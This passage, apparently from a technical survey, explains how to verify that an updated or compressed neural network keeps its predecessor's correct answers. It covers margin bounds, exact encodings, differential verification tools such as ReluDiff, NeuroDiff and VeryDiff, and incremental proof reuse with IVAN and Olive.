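Margin preservation is transitive, like inclusion, as long as the region and the correct class stay the same. Baninajjar and colleagues prove the same for the computed bounds. If the linear program gives a positive bound for each of two successive updates, it would also give a positive bound for the first version against the third. The owner can therefore rely on the earlier proofs without repeating them.

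With a threshold, the allowances add up over successive updates, as they do for ε-equivalence. However, a gain proved for one update can offset a loss allowed in another.

### Experiments on compressed networks

Baninajjar and colleagues tested the method on compressed networks, comparing each with its original in both directions. The main original networks had seven layers of 200 units. Some compressed versions were made by pruning, quantization or distillation, and others were "verification-friendly" networks, whose weights an optimiser adjusts so that many become zero while the network keeps its function. The tests used the first 100 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the first 100 from CIFAR10, keeping only those classified correctly. They let each pixel change by up to 0.001 or 0.01.

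The computation ran on a laptop. For a pruned or quantized MNIST network, it took about 15 seconds per image at the smaller perturbation and 18 at the larger one. For CIFAR10, it took 33 and 44 seconds. It took less than half as long for the distilled networks, which had a single layer of 20 units.

For each pair of networks, the method gives a lower and an upper bound on the difference between their margins. The table shows the average distance between these bounds when each pixel can change by up to 0.001.

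| Compressed network | MNIST, separate | MNIST, joint | Narrower by | CIFAR10, separate | CIFAR10, joint | Narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 1.002 | 0.013 | 98.7% | 0.055 | 0.001 | 98.2% |
| Pruned | 0.967 | 0.065 | 93.3% | 0.055 | 0.005 | 90.9% |
| Verification-friendly | 0.929 | 0.343 | 63.1% | 0.042 | 0.026 | 38.1% |
| Distilled | 1.338 | 0.899 | 32.8% | 0.456 | 0.416 | 8.8% |

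The shared input helps most when the two networks are similar. Quantization rounds the weights but keeps the structure, so the two margins rise and fall together as the input changes. A distilled network has a different structure and weights, so its margins may respond differently to the same change. The benefit should therefore be large for a lightly retrained network and small for one redesigned and trained from scratch.

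Joint analysis can improve the bound enough to change the conclusion. When Baninajjar and colleagues compared the original MNIST networks with the quantized ones, the average lower bound was −0.485 with separate analysis and +0.010 with joint analysis. At the larger perturbation, the averages were −5.165 and −0.649, so joint analysis was still far more precise, but on average it no longer proved that the margins were preserved.

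The direction of the comparison also matters, because an owner who replaces the original with a compressed network needs the compressed one to be right wherever the original was. For pruned and quantized networks, the experiments mostly proved the reverse, that the original was right wherever the compressed network was. Heavier pruning made this easier to prove. Baninajjar and colleagues suggest that lightly pruned networks may be too similar to the original for either to do better, and that heavily pruned ones may be easier to analyse because they have fewer non-zero weights. Pruning may also reduce the scores. On MNIST, the original's margins exceeded those of the pruned networks by about 1.9 on average.

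The distilled MNIST networks had much larger margins than the original, by 18 to 19 on average, despite having only 20 units. They passed the test against the original more often when distilled at a higher "temperature", a number that divides the scores before softmax during distillation. A network trained at a higher temperature needs larger raw scores to reach the same probabilities, which may explain part of the result.

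Baninajjar and colleagues also compared networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings or irregular heartbeats in heart recordings, with a separate network for each patient. On the heart data, distilled networks passed against the originals more often than the originals passed against them. The distilled networks were slightly less accurate, however, averaging 89.1% to 91.9% depending on the temperature, compared with 92.2% for the originals. On both data sets, the method proved fewer cases as the permitted perturbation grew. This could come from real losses of margin or from looser triangles, and the results do not show which.

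### Networks that are always right but fail the test

Another experiment shows how much stronger margin preservation is than inclusion. Baninajjar and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two trained on images altered to fool them, one with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other with changes of up to 0.3. The middle columns give the share of samples for which the method proved that, for changes of up to 0.001, the network in that row is right wherever the other one is. The last three columns give certified accuracy, the share of samples for which a verifier proved that a network is right on the whole region.

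| Network | Against ordinary | Against 0.1 | Against 0.3 | Certified at 0.001 | At 0.01 | At 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0% | 1% | 100% | 89% | 17% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 57% | – | 20% | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| Trained at 0.3 | 57% | 42% | – | 100% | 99% | 87% |

At 0.001 all three networks have a certified accuracy of 100%, so each is correct on the whole of every region, and inclusion must hold for every sample in all six comparisons. The method proved inclusion for at most 57% of samples in any comparison, and for none in one of them. The 42% for the most robust network against the one trained at 0.1 is therefore the share that the method could prove, while the true share is 100%.

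Much of the shortfall comes from comparing margins. If two networks' margins differ anywhere in a region, at most one of them can pass against the other there, even if neither makes an error. The shares for the two directions therefore add up to about 100% at most.

For the two specially trained networks, the method proved inclusion in one direction or the other on only 62% of samples, and in neither direction on the remaining 38%. In those unproved cases, one network may have the larger margin against some rival classes and the smaller one against others, which network has the larger margin may change within the region, or the triangles may be too loose.

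For this experiment, the owner would have done better to verify the new network alone, because a network that is right on the whole region satisfies inclusion with respect to every predecessor. A comparison is more useful when the new network still makes errors on the region, because verifying it alone then fails even if it is right everywhere its predecessor was.

The margin results did contain information that certified accuracy at 0.001 lacked. The network trained at 0.3 passed more often against the one trained at 0.1 than the other way round, and it was also far more robust at 0.04, where its certified accuracy was 87% compared with 29%. But the two passed equally often against the ordinary network, despite this difference. With only three networks, it is hard to know how well margins at a small perturbation predict robustness at a larger one.

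### Whether larger margins are desirable

A larger margin leaves room for rounding errors, small input changes and losses in later updates. It also makes verification easier. On 27 small test problems, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found that properties were easy to prove or refute when they held or failed by a wide margin, and much harder when the margin was narrow.

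Margins also determine probabilities. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives a formula for a classifier's confidence in its answer, and the same formula gives the probability of the right class:

p_c = 1 / (1 + sum over rivals j of exp(−(score of c − score of j))).

The probability a network gives the right class increases when any margin increases. So if margin preservation holds at an input, the new network gives the right class at least as high a probability as the old one did. This is true even where both networks are wrong, whereas inclusion puts no condition on such inputs.

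This advantage holds only on the regions the owner has tested, which usually surround pictures that the networks already classify correctly. Suppose the new network is the old one with all its scores doubled. It passes the exact margin test on every region where the old network was right, but it is also more confident in every error. With two classes, doubling a wrong answer's lead from 2 to 4 raises its predicted probability from 88% to 98%.

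Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes how the standard loss raises the correct class's margins on training examples, often until all are positive, while nothing does the same for misclassified test inputs. According to *No Free Efficiency*, margins can keep growing after the network stops making training errors. This growth does not always make the probabilities less reliable, but it adds to overconfidence when accuracy does not improve.

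Language models can have the same problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) analyses a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It proves that the training objective always rewards a larger margin, so a model that lacks the relevant facts can become more certain without learning them. The paper proposes limiting the margin.

Reducing margins can be an improvement. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) combines the scores of a fine-tuned language model with those of a second model. The fine-tuned model was accurate on a set of commonsense questions but put nearly all its probability on one option, even when it was wrong. Combining the scores reduced the median margin from 22.1 to 3.8 and spread the probabilities more widely. An owner who required updates to preserve margins would probably reject this one,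 even if it kept every right answer.

An owner who needs only the network's answers can use the footnote's version of the test and ignore the size of the margins. But anyone who also uses the probabilities has to check them separately, including on inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose a hospital refers a case to a doctor whenever the network's confidence is below 90%, and the network gives a wrong answer with 88% confidence. An update that doubles all the scores raises that confidence to 98%, so the doctor no longer sees the case.

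## Algorithms that analyse two networks together

The linear programs for comparing margins give both networks the same input but relax each ReLU separately, so they can fail even when the two networks are identical. A retrained network usually resembles its predecessor layer by layer, and a method that uses this resemblance can compute much tighter bounds. Most such methods prove equivalence or compare two runs of one network, so they need some adaptation to prove inclusion.

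### One product network

The simplest approach is to place the two networks side by side, connect both to the same inputs, and add a last layer that subtracts the old network's outputs from the new one's. The result, called a product network, is an ordinary feed-forward network, so any existing verifier can check whether its output stays within ε of zero. If both networks have layers of 200 units, the product network has layers of 400.

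This approach is weak because an ordinary verifier treats corresponding units in the two halves as unrelated. Suppose retraining changes a single unit from ReLU(0.99x) to ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1. The new output minus the old is always between 0 and 0.01. If we bound the two units separately, the old one ranges from 0 to 0.99 and the new one from 0 to 1, so the difference could be anything from −0.99 to 1. A product network with triangle relaxations does better because both units receive the same x. But at x = 0 the triangles still allow the new unit to output 0.5 while the old one outputs 0, or the old unit to output 0.495 while the new one outputs 0. The difference can therefore range from −0.495 to 0.5, about 100 times as wide as the true range.

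Later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add them up. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers, in which the new network is the old one with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Separate analysis put the difference between the outputs in the range −25.76 to 22.93, and the product network narrowed this only to −21.36 to 19.13. They also built product networks from two identical networks and gave them to two existing verifiers. One had not finished after several hours, and the other cannot prove that the copies agree, however long it runs.

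Version 2.0 of the query language VNN-LIB lets a query name both networks, so users no longer have to build the product network themselves. To check inclusion, a user sets the two networks' inputs equal and asks for a counterexample. The solver can use any method to search for one.

### Exact encodings

An exact encoding avoids approximation errors altogether. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, describe both networks in one mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Take a unit whose input s lies between a negative number m and a positive number M. Its output y must satisfy

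y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ M · q and y ≤ s − m · (1 − q),

where q is either 0 or 1. When q is 0, the third condition forces y to be 0. When q is 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ s, so y equals s. These are the two modes of a ReLU.

To test Top-1 equivalence, the solver maximises the new network's highest score minus its score for the class that the old network chose. The networks are equivalent if this maximum is zero. To test inclusion with the same encoding, the owner fixes the right class, requires the old network to rank it first, and maximises the new network's score for each other class minus its score for the right class. This problem is simpler because the old network's choice is already fixed.

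Kleine Büning and colleagues tested a network that reads digits from images of 8 × 8 pixels and has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. For each of several pruned and distilled versions, they searched for the largest distance from a typical image within which the version always gave the same class as the original. For pruned networks, this distance stayed roughly constant until half the weights had been removed, and it was much smaller for networks that had lost 80% or 90%. Each search took between one and 30 minutes on a laptop. Checking a looser requirement, that the old network's answer be among the new network's top two, was harder and did not always finish within three hours.

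In one counterexample found by Kleine Büning and colleagues, the original network classified a digit as 5 and a version with half the weights classified it as 0. They judged that the original was wrong and suggested retraining it on that image. An equivalence check reports such an image as a violation, but an inclusion check would not.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. They describe each ReLU with input z and output h by the statement "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". The formula describes both networks in this way and adds the condition that their outputs violate the chosen kind of equivalence. If no values make the formula true, the networks are equivalent.

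The solver took about 25 minutes to confirm that a network with 5.6 million parameters was equivalent to an exact copy of itself, but identical copies are an easy case. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed two of the 7,960 weights in a much smaller network, every check exceeded the ten-minute limit. The largest pair of separately trained networks that they proved equivalent had 35 hidden units in one network and two layers of 15 in the other. The task was to recognise three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits, which has only 1,024 possible inputs, so an owner could have run both networks on all of them.

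Another of their tests, closer to retraining, compared versions of a lane-keeping controller after 30, 35 and 40 passes through its training data. The solver took about two seconds to find that the versions were not identical. But it could not determine within ten minutes whether their steering outputs always stayed within 0.5 of each other, even though 0.5 is almost a quarter of the full steering range of about 2.1.

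### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced for neural networks with their tool ReluDiff, pairs each unit of the old network with the corresponding unit of the new one. It bounds the difference within each pair, starting at the inputs, where the difference is zero. Suppose a unit outputs a in the old network and a + d in the new one, and the weight on one of its outgoing connections has changed from w to w′. The contribution to the next layer then changes by

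w′ · (a + d) − w · a = w′ · d + (w′ − w) · a.

The term w′ · d passes on the difference that has already built up, and (w′ − w) · a adds the effect of the changed weight. If a unit's output rises from 3 to 3.1 and the weight from 2 to 2.2, the change is 2.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.82. The difference between the two units' inputs is the sum of these changes over all incoming connections, plus any change in the bias.

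The next step is to work out how the ReLU affects that difference. Over a given region, each of the two units is always active, always inactive or undecided, so there are nine combinations. In the table, p is the old unit's input, p′ is the new unit's input, and d is now p′ − p.

| Old unit | New unit | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| inactive | active | p′ |
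| active | inactive | −p |
| inactive | undecided | ReLU(p′) |
| undecided | inactive | −ReLU(p) |
| active | undecided | the larger of d and −p |
| undecided | active | the smaller of d and p′ |
| undecided | undecided | between 0 and d |

In all nine cases the result lies between 0 and d, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

For the unit that changed from ReLU(0.99x) to ReLU(x), the difference before the ReLU is 0.01x, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Both units are undecided, so the difference after the ReLU also lies between −0.01 and 0.01. This range is about 50 times narrower than the product network's bounds, although the true lower limit is 0. ReluDiff's main published algorithm uses a looser upper limit here and would give 1 instead of 0.01. Paulsen and colleagues state the tighter limit in a footnote and explain that they had not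 yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

When the two networks are identical, every weight difference is zero, so the difference between their neuron values stays zero through all the layers. ReluDiff proves this in less than a second. In the example with rounded weights, it showed that the output difference lies between −0.53 and 6.81, a range less than a fifth as wide as the product network's.

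If the bounds are still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region. To choose which input to split, it multiplies the difference between the two networks' slopes for each input by the width of that input's range, and picks the input with the largest result. A verifier for a single network would usually split the input that affects the output most, but that input may affect both networks in the same way, so splitting it would hardly tighten the bounds on their difference. On one set of collision-avoidance problems, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 pieces, while the verifier ReluVal, working on the product network, needed more than 66 million.

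Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff and two existing verifiers on 842 properties. The networks included 45 that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, and digit classifiers with up to four layers of 1,024 units. ReluDiff proved 745 of the properties, and neither of the existing verifiers proved more than 413. ReluDiff had the most trouble with the largest digit classifier, for which it proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by up to 3 of its 255 brightness steps.

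In these tests, every new network was a copy of the old one with its weights reduced from 32 to 16 bits. This typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%, while retraining can change it much more.

### Keeping track of where the difference comes from

ReluDiff often replaces a difference with two constants, its lowest and highest possible values, and loses the information about how the difference depends on the input. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, use sloping bounds instead. If the difference d before the ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the difference after it lies between

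−l · (d − u)/(u − l) and u · (d − l)/(u − l).

For the single changed unit, these bounds are 0.005x − 0.005 and 0.005x + 0.005. They are 0.01 apart at any given x, whereas the constant bounds are 0.02 apart. The term 0.005x can also cancel against other terms containing x in later layers.

NeuroDiff also represents some of the differences with symbolic variables. Suppose a difference s lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and reaches the output by two paths, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −2. If the verifier tracks only the range of each term, it adds the two ranges and gets −0.05 to 0.05. Keeping s as a variable lets it calculate 3s − 2s = s, so the range stays at −0.01 to 0.01. However, variables make the computation larger, and introducing one in a later layer removes those from earlier layers. NeuroDiff therefore limits their number and prioritises undecided units in the earliest layers,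 where errors have the most layers left in which to grow.

Paulsen, Wang and colleagues compare the methods on another small network with rounded weights.

| Method | Bounds on new output minus old output |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and a named difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The two techniques work best together. On the largest digit classifier, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps, one pass of an improved ReluDiff bounded the output difference by 3.80 on average. Names alone reduced this bound to 3.77, sloping bounds alone to 2.39, and both together to 1.30. On one property of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, with a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff succeeded for 41 networks and the improved ReluDiff for 15.

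VeryDiff (Teuber et al., 2024) uses zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. It computes one zonotope each for the old network, the new network and their difference. For the single changed unit, the difference is 0.005x + 0.005e, where e is a new variable for the approximation error. This covers the same range as NeuroDiff's sloping bounds. The variable e stays in the formulas through all later layers, so errors can cancel as they do with named differences.

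### Which pairs of networks are suitable

All three tools require the two networks to have the same number of layers. If a layer is wider in one network than in the other, the owner can pad the narrower layer with zeros. An owner who enlarged the old network with a function-preserving extension and then continued training already has a version of the old network in the new network's shape, namely the extended network before that training.

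Network C from the one-dimensional example shows how this works. Written with C's architecture, the old network is f(x) + 0 · ReLU(x − 0.5), and training raises the added unit's output weight from 0 to 10. On [0.5, 1] the added unit's output ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the rule for changed weights bounds the change in the network's output between 0 and 5. The lower limit of 0 proves that C's margin is at least as large as f's everywhere in this half, where "positive" is the correct label. Below 0.5 the added unit outputs zero, so the network's output doesn't change. ε-equivalence accepted C only with a tolerance above 5, but the lower limit of the same bound is enough to prove that C is at least as good as f.

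Two networks that started from different random weights are poorly suited to joint analysis even if they have the same shape, because units in the same position may do different jobs. Continued training usually keeps corresponding units in the same positions, but many small weight changes can still add up. If a unit has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and retraining raises half of its weights by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, its weighted sum for the same inputs can shift by up to 5 in either direction. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that larger weight differences can reduce the advantage of differential verification.

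### Why near ties defeat a bound on the difference

Suppose differential verification shows that the margin between two classes changes by at most d anywhere in a region. The owner can get this bound directly by adding a last layer to both networks that subtracts one class's score from the other's. The new margin stays positive wherever the old one is greater than d. But if d is 0.05 and the old margin at some input is 0.01, the new margin could be as low as −0.04, so the bound doesn't determine which class the new network scores higher.

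Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the old network's two best classes nearly tie, so a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs proves it only if the bound rules out any drop in the margin. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification in general, however a tool represents its bounds. In their experiments, tracking the difference slowed Top-1 checks.

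They therefore proposed a property that leaves out the near ties. The new network has to give the same class as the old one only where the old one gives its answer a probability of at least δ, for some δ of 50% or more. To check this with linear conditions, we need to know what the probability implies about the margins. Let m_j be the margin of the chosen class over rival j. By the earlier formula for a class's probability, the chosen class reaches δ exactly when the sum of exp(−m_j) over all rivals is at most (1 − δ)/δ. Every term in the sum is positive, so each one must also be at most (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives

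m_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every rival j.

At 90% confidence the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.2, and at 99% it is about 4.6. If the verifier can show that no margin falls by as much as 2.2, the new network gives the same class wherever the old one was at least 90% confident. Conversely, if margins can fall by up to d, the guarantee covers every input where the old network's confidence is above 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for d = 1 and 99.3% for d = 5.

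With two classes, the margin condition is equivalent to the probability condition. With more classes, it is weaker. For example, if there are ten classes and all nine margins equal ln 9, the probability is only 50%. The check therefore covers some inputs where the old network is less confident than δ. This can make the property harder to prove, but any proof is still sound. An earlier method approximated the softmax step with 35 straight segments, and Teuber and colleagues prove that their single set of linear conditions is more precise.

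### Results for confident answers

Leaving out near ties makes it possible to verify regions much larger than the neighbourhood of one picture. Teuber and colleagues took networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and compared them with versions that had been pruned and then trained further. They defined the regions by how many standard deviations each input could be from its average. VeryDiff proved 77 queries, while α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, proved 18 when run on product networks.

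The table also includes their tests of ε-equivalence on collision-avoidance networks and digit classifiers. The new networks were pruned versions of the old ones, and some had further training. The speedups are medians over problems that both tools solved.

| Property | Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | collision avoidance | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
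| ε-equivalence | digits | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
| ε-equivalence, as NeuroDiff defines it | collision avoidance | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| ε-equivalence, as NeuroDiff defines it | digits | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |
| Same class where the old network is confident | particle physics | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) | 325 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on one refinement step. For the digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff (110 compared with 62), probably because it searches for them with adversarial attacks. An owner who suspects that an update has lost answers could therefore run an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack finds nothing.

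Some of the guarantees are also very weak. For three of the particle-physics networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident, which requires a margin of about 16.

### Adapting the confidence-based property to inclusion

A proof of the confidence-based property at 90% guarantees that the new network repeats every error the old one makes with at least 90% confidence. If the old network mistakes a lorry for open road with 97% confidence, a new network that recognises the lorry fails the check. Teuber and colleagues treat the old network's confidence as trustworthy, which is reasonable when the new network is meant to be a compressed copy, but less so when the owner is retraining the old network to fix its errors, since networks are often overconfident when wrong.

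The remedy is to use the right class in place of the old network's answer:

for every x in X: if f gives the right class a probability of at least δ, then g is right on x.

This is inclusion restricted to the old network's confident right answers. The same threshold of ln(δ/(1 − δ)) applies, and the new network can correct any error. However, the owner needs to know the right class throughout the region, which usually means going back to small regions around labelled examples. The original property can cover such large regions because it needs no labels.

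Neither version guarantees that the new network keeps right answers that the old one gave with low confidence. In the one-dimensional example, B's output is 0.15 higher than f's everywhere, so B agrees with f wherever f is more than about 53.7% confident. B therefore passes at a threshold of 54%, as does A. But B is wrong on [0.45, 0.5), where f is right with between 52.5% and 53.7% confidence.

To prove full inclusion, the owner can rely on the bound on the difference wherever the old network is right by a margin greater than d over every rival. Where the old network is right but its margin over some rival is d or less, the owner has to verify the new network by another method, such as an exact encoding or repeated splitting. When the two networks are very similar, d is small and few inputs need the other method.

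### Splitting on the difference itself

Methods that compare two runs of a single network also offer a different way to split a problem. They typically check global robustness, which is robustness over all inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on RaVeN, an earlier tool that tracks the difference between the two runs at every unit and uses the same kind of sloping bounds as NeuroDiff.

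Branch and bound is the standard way to improve such bounds. The verifier divides an unsolved problem into two, computes new bounds for each part, and repeats this until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. Verifiers for single networks usually choose an undecided ReLU and split the problem by whether its input is positive or negative. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, instead chooses a pair of corresponding units and splits the problem by whether their difference before the ReLU is positive or negative.

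If the difference d is positive, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, and if d is negative, it lies between d and 0. Splitting on the sign therefore removes the parts of the sloping bounds that allowed a positive difference to become negative, or the reverse. But splitting doesn't determine the exact difference after the ReLU, which also depends on whether each unit is active, so SABRE is incomplete and may leave some problems unsolved however often it splits.

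The running time depends heavily on which pair is split, and trying every pair would take too long. SABRE uses the dual of the linear program, a related problem whose solution also bounds the output difference. This bound is a sum with separate terms for individual pairs of units, so SABRE can estimate how much each split would help without solving the resulting problems. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems, and in less time, than methods that split on individual units, and it also did better than splitting on randomly chosen pairs.

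Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) adapted VeryDiff's method to two runs of one network in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. The previous best method for their property could handle networks with about 15 ReLUs, and theirs can handle a layer of 500 or six layers of 50. They also propose a weaker property, under which two different answers count as a violation only if the network is confident in both. Applied to an old and a new network, this property would allow the new one to become unsure about an input, which may be acceptable if a person reviews unsure answers. But a confident correction of a confident error would still count as a violation.

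RaVeN and SABRE would need several changes before they could compare an old network with a new one. Both runs would receive the same input, so the difference at the input layer would be zero instead of a small range. The tools calculate the difference at the next layer as w · d because both runs use the same weights. For two networks, they would need the full rule, including the term (w′ − w) · a and any change in the biases. SABRE would also have to include these terms when it estimates which split will help most. The sloping bounds for the ReLU could stay as they are, because they depend only on the difference between the two units' inputs. To prove inclusion, the tools would also need the condition that the old network is right, which involves the old network's scores as well as the differences.

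## Carrying proven properties across an update

Inclusion protects every right answer the old network gave, whether or not anyone had proved it right. An owner who has already proved things about the old network can ask for something narrower, which is that those things remain true. This relation, specification preservation, starts from a list of properties. Each property pairs a set of inputs P with a set of acceptable outputs Q, and the list holds the ones the owner has proved of the old network f. The new network g preserves the specification if

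for every pair (P, Q) on the list and every x in P: g(x) is in Q.

The list can also hold relational properties such as monotonicity, which inclusion can't express because it judges each input separately.

If a listed property is that the right class wins throughout P, then f is right on all of P, so preservation and inclusion require the same thing there. But if f is wrong at even one input in a region, the property is false for that region and is not listed. Inclusion then still protects all of f's right answers in the region, but preservation doesn't protect any of them.

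Suppose we have proved that the one-dimensional network f outputs "negative" on [0, 0.4] and "positive" on [0.7, 1]. B switches to "positive" at 0.45, so it satisfies both properties, although it is wrong on [0.45, 0.5), where f is right. The network x − 0.7 also satisfies both properties but is wrong on 20% of inputs, twice as many as f.

In return, the owner gets a simpler check. Once the properties are listed, the definition no longer involves the old network f, so an ordinary verifier can check the new network g alone. The proof for f can still save work, though, because g usually resembles f.

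### Output containment

A proof that a network's outputs stay within safe limits usually works with sets of values larger than those the network actually produces. This leaves slack, so the values of a slightly changed network may still fit inside the same sets. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) uses this slack to carry a proof from one version of a driving network to the next.

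In one form of the argument, the old proof relies on an abstract network, a simpler network whose outputs over the region include all of f's. If those outputs lie within the safe set, f is safe. Now suppose the owner shows that the abstract network's outputs include all of g's as well. Then

outputs of g ⊆ outputs of the abstract network ⊆ safe set,

and g is safe without a new proof about the safe set.

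The other form uses the boxes that the old proof recorded for each layer's values. Suppose the first layer computes a = ReLU(2x) for x in [0, 1], the recorded box for a is [0, 2.5], and the output a − 1 must stay below 2. After retraining, the layers compute a = ReLU(2.2x) and 1.1a − 1. The new first layer gives values up to 2.2, which fit in the box, and the new last layer turns any value in the box into an output of at most 1.75, so the property still holds. Each check involves a single layer, so a computer can run the checks in parallel.

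If the first weight had risen to 2.6, a could reach 2.6 and the first check would fail, although the output would still be at most 1.86. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When a check fails, Cheng and Yan enlarge the box that failed it and carry that box forward until a later box contains the result. In the worst case, the check fails in the first layer, no later box contains the result, and the owner has to verify the whole network again.

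Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that uses a camera to follow a lane. They fine-tuned its network four times and re-proved the property after each update. With the parts of the check running in parallel, re-proving took between 4% and 9% of the original time for three of the updates and 38% for the other, where the original proof had been quick. When the weights stayed the same and only the input region grew, the new check took between 0.2% and 5% of the original time. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, which process the raw image, because verification tools could not handle the full network.

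Containment ignores which input produces which output. For example, D(x) = 0.4 − x is mostly wrong, but it has the same output range as f, so it would pass any containment test that f passes. The method therefore suits limits that apply to the whole region, such as a maximum steering angle. It can establish correctness only where the same answer is right for every input in the region, because the safe set can then consist of the outputs that give that answer.

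### Starting from the old proof

Branch and bound produces a tree of cases. At each branching point, the verifier assumes that the input to a ReLU is non-negative on one side and negative on the other. Each leaf of a finished proof is a case that the bounds could settle. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts checking the new network at the leaves of the old network's tree.

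In a small example, the old proof has nine nodes: four branching points and five leaves. Proving the new network from scratch would take nine bound computations, one per node. Starting at the leaves takes five, because the verifier skips the four branching points, which were too hard to prove without splitting. IVAN can also remove a split that barely improved the old bounds, along with one of the two subtrees below it. In the example, this reduces the five cases to three, and the verifier proves all three.

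Reusing the old proof's division into cases is sound even though the weights have changed. IVAN takes only this division from the old proof and recomputes every bound with the new weights. The input to a ReLU is always either negative or non-negative, so the leaves of the proof tree together cover every input whatever the weights are. If IVAN can't verify a leaf, it splits the leaf further, preferring splits that worked well on the old network. The two networks must have the same structure because the tree refers to individual ReLUs.

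Ugare and colleagues also prove when the old tree is certain to be enough, for updates that change only the last layer's weights. The total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) must be at most

|lower bound from the old proof| / (size of the property's coefficients × largest size of the last layer's input).

Suppose the old proof showed that a single output stays at least 0.5 above its limit, and the vector entering the last layer never has a Euclidean norm above 10. Then the same tree still proves the property after any change to that output's last-layer weights with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.05.

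The experiments used networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof on classifiers for digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on collision-avoidance networks. The largest gain was on a digit problem that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN. The table gives speedups for three of the classifiers, using each of the two ideas alone and both together.

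| Network | Weights rounded to | Old tree only | Old ranking of splits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 16 bits | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| Digits, fully connected | 8 bits | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Photographs, wide | 16 bits | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Photographs, wide | 8 bits | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deep | 16 bits | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| Photographs, deep | 8 bits | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

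The gains are smaller with the coarser rounding, which changes the weights more. In one case, reusing the old tree alone made the check a third slower than starting from scratch. Retraining can change weights more than rounding does, so these figures are probably optimistic for a retrained network.

IVAN has no preferred order for checking the leaves. Olive, the tool introduced by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, starts with the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks them by how low the old bound was and how deep the leaf is in the tree, since a low bound deep in the tree is less likely to be an artefact of the approximation. One version of Olive always follows this ranking, and another sometimes tries lower-ranked leaves in case the old tree is misleading.

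The tests covered 1,445 problems on 15 pruned or quantized networks. Compared with a fresh run of branch and bound, IVAN's average speedups ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 and Olive's from 1.7 to 36. Olive's advantage came almost entirely from problems where the new network violated the property, since a single counterexample ends the search. Where the property held, both tools had to check every leaf and took about the same time. IVAN solved more of the problems that the fresh run could not finish within the time limit, roughly 100 compared with roughly 80 for either version of Olive. There is therefore more reason to use Olive when an update is suspected of breaking the property than when the property is expected to hold.

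Some information from a proof can't safely be reused after the weights change. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU modes that the verifier has shown to be impossible. For example, if two units have inputs x − 0.5 and 0.4 − x, no x makes both inputs positive, so the verifier can skip every case that assumes both are. If retraining changes the second input to 0.6 − x, both are positive when x is between 0.5 and 0.6, and skipping those cases could make the verifier miss a counterexample.

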